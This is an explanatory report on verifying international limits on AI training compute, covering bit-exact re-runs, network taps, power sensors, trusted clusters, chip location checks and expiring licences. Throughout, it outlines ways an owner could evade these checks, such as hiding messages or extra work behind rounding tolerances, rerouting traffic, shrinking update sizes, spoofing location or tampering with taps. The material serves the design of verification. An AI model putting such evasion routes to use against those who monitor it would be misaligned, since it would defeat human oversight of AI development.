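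A re-run of honestly declared training may not give exactly the same weights as the original run. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

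An AI chip splits long sums into parts in a way that depends on the chip's design, the software and the batch size (the number of inputs it processes together). In its developer's own tests, *EigenAI* (2026) produced identical outputs every time on the same type of chip, but never between an A100 and an H100, two generations of Nvidia hardware. During training, such differences accumulate from step to step.

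Inspectors can allow for small differences, and this works well against crude cheating. *DiFR* (2025) compares a model's output with that of a trusted copy using the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished the declared model almost perfectly from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers, with no added overhead for the provider. *OVIG* (2026) applies a measured tolerance to training. But any tolerance leaves room to cheat. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) warns that an owner could hide messages in a model's output or conceal extra work on a monitored server, and blame the differences on rounding.

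Cankaya, who works at MIRI, found that most of the variation in inference is predictable. With unmodified software, repeated calculations matched exactly when the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines that add parallel results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also built a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the exact values a 4-billion-parameter model had computed on several types of Nvidia chip. The owner would need to log only the batch size for each pass and a description of the hardware and software. These experiments did not cover training.

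Developers can also change the software so that the order of each sum stays fixed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab did this for inference in September 2025 and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. Other developers later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent and made reinforcement learning fully repeatable. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the owner cannot fix the data order in advance. The defence that Choi and colleagues proposed depends on that fixed order and does not work here, but with the repeatable software inspectors could at least re-run a segment exactly.

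Some frontier developers have their own reasons to adopt repeatable training, such as easier debugging. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese frontier model, as deterministic from end to end. Determinism makes results repeatable on the same system, but inspectors may have to re-run the training on different chips.

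In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made training exactly repeatable across different types of hardware. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s, forcing every operation into a fixed order. Anyone can replay a training step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and compare the result bit for bit.

Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary software, and computing a hash at every step cut the speed by another 22 per cent on the full cluster. The 5.2 figure is partly due to a slow network, which slowed the ordinary software more. Even at 5.2 times slower, the 30-day run in the worked example would take about five months. The model was also small. Its training used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula 6 × P × D, roughly 1/2,600 of the reference threshold.

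*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by making the sums exact, so that their order no longer matters. It uses a 4-bit format whose numbers have so few digits that the chip can usually add them without rounding. The software checks which results are certain to be exact and recomputes the others. In a 200-step test, an 8-billion-parameter model had identical weights at every step on AMD and Nvidia chips. With larger inputs, training steps on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer than in ordinary 4-bit training. With smaller inputs, they took up to 77.3 per cent longer. This overhead is much lower than that of Donaghy and colleagues' method, but *CertiSum* works only with its 4-bit format, and 200 steps are a small part of a real training run.

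When a computation can be repeated exactly, inspectors don't need to set a tolerance for differences, so an owner can't use the tolerance to hide a false declaration. False alarms can still occur. *EigenAI* reports that some mismatches came from faulty memory and stopped once error correction was turned on. Inspectors should therefore repeat the test after a single mismatch before accusing anyone.

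### Unknown chips, trade secrets and altered logs

Inspectors can only sample registered chips, so the scheme does not cover hidden sites. Registering new chips helps, but many older ones lack the security features that Shavit's logging needs. Some declared chips would also go unmonitored. The same hardware runs climate models and other scientific work, which Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish from training, so owners would have to exempt some chips. If China exempted 2 per cent of its 1.12 million H100-equivalents, those chips could cross the reference threshold in 13 days. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for monitoring hardware in selected data centres, which gives no information about activity elsewhere.

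Re-running training also requires the weights, code and data that a developer most wants to keep from a rival. Choi and colleagues assumed that inspectors could see all of this and left confidentiality to later research. Shavit proposes a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The owner loads the requested segment, and the cluster checks it against the hashes supplied earlier, re-runs it and reports only whether the segment passed. The owner has to be sure that the cluster won't leak the material, and the inspectors that it won't report false passes.

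Shavit expects the parties may need a separate cluster for each type of chip. It would ease that problem if different types of chip could reproduce each other's results exactly, because one maker's chips could then check work done on another's. Donaghy, Rhyner and their colleagues ran their experiments on Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips and ordinary processors, but a cluster shared by the United States and China would also have to reproduce work done on Huawei's chips.

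*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes another way to protect secrets, which is to recompute small parts of a run inside a protected area of a processor. *OVIG* warns that such areas can still be open to attack. *OVIG* also says that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

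The logging may be the hardest part to trust. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. If inspectors noticed it only half the time, they would need about twice as many samples. A government could also press its own chipmaker to build in a way to switch off the logging. Under the reference agreement, the United States would have to trust Huawei's firmware, and China would have to trust Nvidia's.

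Shavit suggests open designs for the security parts of a chip. Rivals could examine these designs for backdoors but would still need assurance that the factory had followed them. To avoid relying on the chip's own logs, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that inspectors can later check whether the declared work matches the traffic.

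## Monitoring devices fitted to existing data centres

Many existing AI chips cannot support the logging Shavit proposes, so several groups of researchers suggest leaving the chips unchanged and installing monitoring equipment around them. Inspectors would then examine the data passing through the cables and the electricity supplied to the chips, without having to rely on the chips' own records.

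### Network taps, power sensors and a trusted cluster

A large AI job runs on many chips, which exchange data through cables and switches. A network tap copies or measures that data. On a fibre-optic cable, the tap can use a simple splitter that diverts part of the light to a recorder. Inspectors can then check whether the traffic fits the work the owner has declared.

A tap covers only the cable it sits on, so an owner could evade it by laying another cable or by choosing hidden work that needs little communication between chips. Power sensors make such evasion harder, because busy chips use more electricity than idle ones. Inspectors estimate how much energy the declared work should take and compare the estimate with the meter reading. In the worked example, 10,000 H100s used 7.2 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. If the declared work explained only 5 gigawatt-hours, the owner would have to account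 for the other 2.2, which is about what 3,000 of the chips use in that time.

The estimate must include how efficiently the work ought to run. Otherwise an owner could declare a badly written job that leaves the chips idle half the time, then use that time for undeclared work. Small percentage errors matter more at larger sites. With a 5 per cent margin of error, an owner could hide 5,000 H100s at a site with 100,000, enough to cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about two months.

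To check whether the declared program would have produced the traffic they recorded, inspectors also need a trusted cluster like the one Shavit proposed, which re-runs a sample of the captured work and compares the results.

### One batch from the server to the answer

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how these parts could work together. Suppose a Chinese data centre claims to run only one declared model for its users, and it answers a batch of requests at ten in the morning.

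A tap on the server's cable records requests and replies. The equipment computes a hash of the recording, and the American inspectors receive the hash and the time. The owner keeps the recording, in readable form, for as long as the agreement requires. The inspectors learn nothing about the content from the hash, but the owner can no longer alter the recording unnoticed.

Some weeks later, the inspectors choose this batch at random from their list of hashes. The owner must load the recording and the model into the trusted cluster. The cluster checks the recording against the hash, runs the declared model on the same requests and compares the new replies with the old ones. It then reports the result in a format both governments agreed on beforehand, such as "match" or "no match". The inspectors never see the requests, the replies or the model.

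Storing the evidence would be cheap for a text service. Suppose the owner divides 10,000 chips into groups of 64 and each group generates 10,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, a month of replies would take up about 16 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. The traffic inside a training run is far too large to store, so the owner would have to keep the data and checkpoints and regenerate the traffic later. The regenerated traffic will match the original hash only if the re-run reproduces every bit.

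The short answers also protect secrets. A thousand yes-or-no answers a month carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while a model with 110 billion parameters takes up 220 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Someone who had rigged the cluster might still leak something small, such as an encryption key, by varying how long each answer took. Releasing the answers at fixed times would prevent this.

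Another version of the paper, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, assumes that both sides are states with the world's best hacking abilities. Its standard is that evasion should be either very likely to fail or too small to matter, and that the equipment should not make the data centre easier to attack.

### Telling training from inference

Under the reference agreement, inspectors would particularly want to know whether a building is training a model when its operator claims it serves users. The traffic between chips is a good clue. Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it side by side, each on different data. After every step, the copies combine their corrections to the weights so that they stay identical. Copies that only answer users don't need to exchange these corrections.

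Each copy of a model sends out far more data during training than when serving users. If the 110-billion-parameter model from the worked example trains on 16 million tokens per step, a step takes about 2.7 seconds on 10,000 H100s, and each copy has to send out 110 billion corrections. At two bytes each, that is 220 gigabytes per step, or about 80 gigabytes a second. A copy that writes 10,000 tokens a second for users sends out about 40 kilobytes a second, roughly two million times less.

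Heavy traffic between servers is not enough on its own to show that a model is being trained, however, because servers that share one copy of a model also exchange large amounts of data during inference. Inspectors therefore have to know how the owner has divided up the chips, and look at the traffic between copies.

An inference-only kit could turn this clue into a physical limit by slowing those links. Suppose the kit limits each group of 64 chips to sending and receiving 1 megabyte a second, 25 times what the replies in the example need. Exchanging 220 gigabytes of corrections would then take two and a half days. Even if the copies combined their corrections only once every 500 steps, the run would take more than 13 years. A single group working alone would also be too slow, since 64 H100s need about 12 years to reach the threshold.

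Under such a limit, the owner would need two and a half days to load a new version of the model, and a service that handles video would need faster links. Compressing the corrections would speed up training, so the parties would have to revise the limit as methods improved.

Another proposal would build the restriction into new chips. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than two dozen researchers suggested in October 2026 that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models for a period of perhaps ten years, and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that even a large number of these chips could not train a new frontier model efficiently. But the millions of chips already in use can still train models, so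 the parties would have to retire them, restrict them with a kit or keep monitoring them.

Reinforcement learning makes it much harder to tell training from inference. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and other chips use the scores to adjust the weights. Writing the attempts can take most of the computing, and the traffic on the cable looks like ordinary inference, with text going in and out. The chips that write the attempts need regular updates to their weights, which a tap could detect. But the owner could shrink these updates by training only a small add-on to the model. If the add-on had 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters, an update would pass through the 1-megabyte link in under four minutes.

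An owner could also send the attempts to an undeclared site and adjust the weights there. In a tap's data, this traffic would look much like replies to a customer. The compute used to generate the attempts could still count towards the threshold. The European Commission counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, and if the reference agreement followed the same rule, chips that never changed a weight could contribute to an undeclared training run.

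Inspectors would therefore need to know who used the replies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the chip-hours, user, model and data for every computing job. The companies would sort the jobs into categories such as research, service to customers and internal use, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, during which companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think more auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent.

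That would be precise enough to confirm a large shift, such as the fall in the paper's example from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute going to research on new capabilities. It is less helpful for detecting a single run. Six per cent of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China is about 67,000, which could cross the reference threshold in under five days.

### Six layers and their common weaknesses

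Each of these methods has gaps, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines them with other kinds of evidence. Mauricio Baker of the policy research organisation RAND and four colleagues published the paper in July 2025. They describe six "layers" of verification and argue that any one of them could verify compliance by itself if the parties developed it fully.

| Layer | What has to hold for it to work | State in July 2025 |
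|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's hardware and software are honest | Some features common; serious problems unsolved, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | The taps see all relevant traffic, and analysts can match it to the declared work | Taps, analysis and trusted clusters still to develop |
| Power and other analog sensors | Declared work can be re-run and adds up to the measured total | Sensors, power models and tamper-proof enclosures still to develop |
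| Whistleblowers | Someone who knows of a breach will report it | Could start with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Accomplices cannot all lie convincingly | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies can reach people, messages or computers that reveal a breach | Already in use for other agreements |

The layers should fail for different reasons. A backdoor in a chip's firmware does not change a power meter's reading, and a forged training record does not stop an engineer from reporting a violation. If each layer missed 30 per cent of violations (an invented figure) and the layers failed independently, six of them would together miss fewer than one in a thousand.

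Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely" independent, and some of them share a weak point. Taps and power sensors both depend on trusted clusters to analyse what they record, so one rigged cluster could make both unreliable. Whistleblowing and interviews fail if only a few loyal people know about the breach. In the extreme case, if the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, the combined system would miss 9 per cent of violations.

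When the paper appeared, governments could have started only the personnel layers at short notice. According to the paper, owners would probably be able to get round the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. For taps, the main open problem was how to show from the traffic that a cluster had run the declared work and nothing else. For sensors, researchers still had to find ways to recognise code and data that an owner had designed to fool a partial re-run.

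Baker and colleagues reviewed plausible designs, drawing on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and released the review as a working paper before formal peer review. They considered only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The 30-day example fits that scope only loosely, and the scope excludes the patient owner who spreads a run over many small sites.

### A verdict under pessimistic assumptions

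Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) address a harder problem in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors must cover small sites as well. They also assume that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty may have to regulate even that work in detail.

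Despite these assumptions, Harack and colleagues' main conclusion is that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. Agreements to pool resources for a common goal are among the easiest to verify, because the shared institution can show its members how it uses those resources. Rules on what data centres compute are much harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate them as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

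Their design for these rules resembles the one already described. Owners would install verification hardware in data centres that does only one job, which makes it easier to examine than a general computer. Both sides would also check and approve a separate data centre that analyses sensitive material without revealing it.

They are less hopeful about verifying weapons and other mobile devices that contain AI. They expect only limited verification even after five years of work, because armies will not want foreigners to examine the software in their weapons. They recommend that governments fund research and change some policies now, which would make a later agreement cheaper and less of a threat to their secrets.

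The finding that verification is possible depends on work that governments have not yet done. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest training runs will grow a thousandfold in the five years before the system is ready.

### What engineers had built by December 2026

Few people work on this equipment. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) reports on an early workshop where about 40 people discussed which tools a treaty would need. By May 2026, the field had grown enough for more than 100 researchers and engineers to attend the *AViD Workshop 2026*, where the topics included re-running, analog sensors and cryptographic proofs. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described the engineers building data-centre verification as a small group.

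Amodo Design, a British engineering firm, is one of the companies involved. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that the firm re-runs parts of a data centre's work and compares the outputs. An outside auditor could then confirm that the servers are running an approved model and not training a new one. The article gives no error rate, cost or completion date, so it is weak evidence that the equipment would withstand someone determined to cheat.

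Free Times also describes Lucid Computing, a company of about 50 people whose software runs in a protected area of the chip. The software checks whether the chip is running a particular model or is being used for training, and reports only yes or no. Because the software runs on the chip, both sides would have to trust the chipmaker. Free Times notes that both companies' methods need the owner's cooperation.

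The best-documented prototype uses cryptography instead of special equipment. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which produces a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model generated a given reply. Anthropic developed it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, a kind of fingerprint of its weights. A customer or inspector can then check each proof against that commitment without seeing the weights.

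The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Preparing the commitment took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

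Proving every reply would be impractical, but inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample. By the formula used for chip inspections, a sample of 300 replies would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a provider that used the wrong model for 1 per cent of its replies. At the measured speed of 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove 300 requests of this length in about 47 minutes. As with training records, the provider would have to commit to its replies before inspectors chose the sample.

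The prototype cannot yet do this for an ordinary AI service. It works with a version of Llama that uses only whole-number arithmetic, while most services use decimal numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when the developers compared 192 replies from the ordinary version with the whole-number version, none matched the whole-number version's preferred word at every position. A looser test would accept small differences but prove less. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its products, and it released the code as a research project that it will not maintain.

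The security work is also unfinished. The developers proved the protocol's mathematical properties with Lean, a program that checks proofs. But Anthropic does not guarantee that the published paper, the Lean version and the working code match, according to Help Net Security. People still have to compare them by hand.

In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help to check compliance with "AI pacing requirements". A valid proof shows where one reply came from, but not what the other chips in the building were doing, so inspectors would still need taps or power sensors to account for those chips.

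Verification of training is further behind. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for it exists yet. They argue for zero-knowledge proofs of training, despite the heavy computation these need.

None of these tools was ready for a treaty by December 2026. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, posted that month on the forum LessWrong, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that an agreement to pause training today would probably require the parties to switch data centres off and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them switch the data centres back on for permitted work. The writer admits to not being an expert, but the point agrees with Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback of shutting down any chips that nobody can monitor.

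### Devices that neither side trusts

The United States and China would each distrust the other's monitoring equipment. An American tap in a Chinese data centre might be used to steal a model, while a Chinese one might miss a hidden run. Free Times reports that China is already sceptical of Western verification technology and has pointed to a 2025 proposal by American lawmakers to track Nvidia's chips and disable them remotely.

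*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design meant to avoid digital devices that both sides must trust. They would have to trust only simple analog parts, which either side can inspect. A splitter in a fibre-optic cable might qualify, since it contains no software. Each government could then attach its own recorder behind the splitter and compare hashes with the other. Each could also supply a cluster to re-run the same batch. The design relies on these duplicate checks and on physical monitoring until zero-knowledge proofs become practical.

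Duplicate checks prevent either side from secretly faking a result, but they can end in a stalemate. If the American cluster reports a mismatch and the Chinese one reports a match, at least one is faulty or rigged, and nobody knows which. The parties would need a procedure for resolving this, such as repeating the test on new machines that both sides pick at random.

The parties could also build the devices together from open designs, as Shavit suggested for parts of the chip itself. Taps and sensors may not need the most advanced chips, so the parties might be able to use older factories that both can supervise. They could then scan a finished chip and compare the scan with the design to confirm that the factory had followed it, but Baker and colleagues list this check among the unsolved problems.

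The parties could also order more devices than they need and take some apart. Suppose one government supplies 200 taps, and the other picks 100 at random to dismantle and installs the rest. The other side has a 97 per cent chance of opening at least one altered tap if the supplier has altered five, and a 50 per cent chance if it has altered only one.

These odds matter differently to the two sides. A spy may need only one altered tap to steal a model, while an owner who wants to hide a large run would probably have to alter many. It would therefore make sense for the owner's government to supply the taps and for the inspecting government to choose which ones to dismantle. The inspectors would need tamper-proof enclosures for the installed taps, so that the owner could not alter them later. They would also have to recognise an altered chip when they dismantled a tap, which could be hard because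 a backdoor can consist of a few changed circuits among millions.

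## Location checks and expiring licences built into chips

Checks built into a chip would travel with it, whereas taps and power sensors monitor only the buildings where they are installed. Some checks would show roughly where the chip is, while others would stop it from working unless an authority kept renewing its permission to run. Researchers designed most of these checks to enforce US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a compute agreement between the two countries could use them too.

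### Measuring distance by delay

Each advanced AI chip, such as an H100, holds its own secret key. To check the chip's location, a server at a known place (a "landmark") sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The landmark verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The number is new every time, so the owner cannot prepare an answer in advance.

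Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses this speed to calculate the greatest possible distance between chip and landmark:

D = 200 × T

Here D is the distance in kilometres and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, usually estimated as half the round trip.

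Suppose a Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Using measured network delays, IAPS gives a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and rules out China. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the radius 4,848 kilometres. A circle of that size includes both Tokyo and Shanghai, so the measurement could not establish which city the chip was in, but IAPS would treat the result as a reason to investigate.

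A fast answer is therefore much more informative than a slow one. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a fast answer limits how far away the chip can be. A slow answer may mean that the chip is distant, the network is busy, the route is roundabout or the owner has delayed the signal. IAPS found that a signal takes about as long to travel between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul.

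The 933-kilometre radius also holds only if the signal went through cable. Radio and laser links can carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed the radius grows to about 1,400 kilometres, and Shanghai, roughly 1,370 kilometres from Osaka, is just inside it. A regulator could guard against such links by always calculating the radius with the higher speed, but IAPS's trials suggest that more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are might then fail the test.

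Landmarks closer to the chip give tighter limits on its location. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends taking about 20 measurements and using the fastest, since congestion can only add time. It cites research systems with a median error below 100 kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, but the reference agreement would need to show that a chip was still in its declared building. Inspectors could put a landmark inside the building, but the time the chip takes to sign its answer would then matter, because each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 kilometres to the radius.

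The system would be cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS had expected the whole system to cost less than $1 million over several years.

### What a location check misses

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is installed, switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method gives little information while chips are in transit or storage, which is when smugglers often divert them. A regulator with a register of chips would notice that one had never responded, but could not tell from this whether it was in a Chinese data centre or still in its box.

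An owner with physical access might also extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the landmark. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, instead propose identifying chips by small physical differences in their hardware. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

A government could also attack the network. It could lease a private fibre line, which is faster than the public internet, to make a chip seem closer than it would over an ordinary connection. IAPS estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. It also cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a chip's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. Either party to the reference agreement could carry out these attacks, and some of the landmarks would have to be on the other party's territory.

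Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip or what it is computing. A Chinese company can rent chips that never leave their authorised building in Malaysia, and an operator can carry out an undeclared training run in a declared data centre.

Signed answers are still useful alongside human inspections, because a non-working replica server could not sign a landmark's challenge even if it passed a visual check. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors such replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers.

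### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced by members of both parties in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The original text, reproduced by Congress.wiki, set a 180-day deadline and allowed any technique that was "feasible and appropriate". An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to one year.

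The requirement may be looser than "verification" suggests, because the bill would also allow site inspections or sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A sworn statement would offer little protection against an owner willing to lie. The signal method is the hardest of the three to evade, and Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, also found it the cheapest.

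The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to publish and pass that version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act had a good chance of becoming law.

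Chipmakers had resisted the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could comply. According to Infobae, the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

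Trade groups also want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22, because nobody can prove a system works at that scale without deploying it. A gradual rollout would avoid the problem, and Nvidia has in effect begun one.

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can report which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI, but not its other customers, to use the software so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If each chip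 counted as one H100, that would be about 0.5 per cent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give hackers new ways into the chips and the systems that depend on them. The Action Fund replies that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so reporting location would require little change. This is a reasonable answer for a feature that only reports. It would be less convincing for one that can switch a chip off, a power the Act would not give anyone, because a single flaw could stop a whole data centre.

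Foreign customers might also prefer a Chinese chip that does not report to Washington. Supporters expect sales to rise instead, because the Commerce Department could approve exports it would otherwise block for fear of smuggling. Neither side has much evidence yet. Shares in IREN and Nebius, two foreign cloud companies that the new rule could affect, rose about 9 per cent after Nvidia's announcement (Moran, 2026, *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*). That suggests investors were not alarmed, but it is little guide to what governments or Chinese buyers would accept.

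### How an offline licence works

Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose a stricter law requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) had already described how such a licence could work without a constant internet connection.

The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. A regulator signs it with a secret key. The owner can download the file or carry it by hand to a data centre with no outside connection. When the chip starts, its firmware checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, so the owner cannot reuse the licence, and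 adds the allowed cycles to a meter.

The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence. If there isn't one, it cannot compute anything. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

A chip's permanent memory limits how short its licences can be. Petrie suggests recording each used licence in the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses, one for each licence, a chip that has to last five years needs licences of at least 18 days on average. Restarts use up the fuses faster, because in this design the chip loses the unused part of its licence when it powers down. The chip could instead request new permission at each start, but the owner would then have to exchange messages with the regulator more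 often.

An owner could try to avoid the licence check by loading older firmware that lacks it. Many chips can block this with a counter that rejects earlier versions. But if a version has a flaw, an owner who never installs a later one can exploit that flaw indefinitely. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie proposes that chips prove they have used their old licences before they receive more. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring several signatures.

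Petrie estimated that developers could build a robust version in about six months and deploy it within a year, with better-protected hardware following in two to four years. Petrie expected the first version to remain vulnerable to physical attacks, but hoped such attacks would be too expensive and unreliable to use on thousands of chips.

Under the reference agreement, a licence would also have to expire before a site could complete a run above the threshold. A seven-day licence would give a site with 100,000 H100s time for a run more than twice the threshold, while a site with 10,000 could reach less than a quarter of it. The regulator could issue shorter licences to larger sites, within the limits set by the fuses.

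### Allowing inference but blocking large training runs

Petrie's meter runs at the same rate whether a chip is training a model or answering users, so it cannot block one and allow the other. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), is meant to do that. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second "guarantee processor" that can see all the data going in and out. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

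The guarantee processors could keep a running total of the computation behind each model. When one chip passes a result to another, it attaches a signed record of the FLOP used to produce it. The next processor adds its own work to the total and passes it on, without counting any work twice. If the next operation would take the total past 10²⁵ FLOP, the processor can block it. Under the reference agreement, the processor would have to let a run continue if the owner had a signed receipt showing that the run had been declared.

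An owner might respond by training several smaller models, each under the threshold, and linking them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model. An owner could also copy a partly trained model to unprotected chips and continue training it there. Petrie and colleagues doubt this would help more than a tenfold increase in compute would, and they suggest setting cautious limits on which models can leave protected chips. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that could mean keeping any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP on protected chips.

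Limiting the speed of data between chips is simpler, because nobody has to count FLOP. The limit could work like the inference-only kit described earlier, with fast links inside small groups of chips and slow links between groups. A group of eight H100s would have enough combined memory to run the 110-billion-parameter model from the worked example for users, but it would take about a century to reach the threshold on its own.

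The group has to be large enough for the models that people want to use. A model ten times as big would need at least 28 H100s just to hold it, so the kit's groups of 64 would still suffice. The limit would be much less effective if the parties lowered the threshold.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites earlier work by Scher and Thiergart on enforcing such limits with networking equipment outside the chip. A limit built into the chip would be harder to remove, but the parties would have to trust the chip. Petrie and colleagues also propose letting authorities sign particular models as safe, so that chips could run them even without a licence. They warn that permanent approval could be dangerous, because people may not find out what a model can do until after its release.

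FlexHEGs are still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect strong physical security and reliable rules to take several years to develop. Early versions might have to compromise on both.

### Who signs the renewal

A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless the regulator renews the licence, whereas under an ordinary ban it keeps running while the regulator gathers evidence and decides what to do. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The owner controls what reaches the chip and so could block an order to stop, but cannot forge a renewal.

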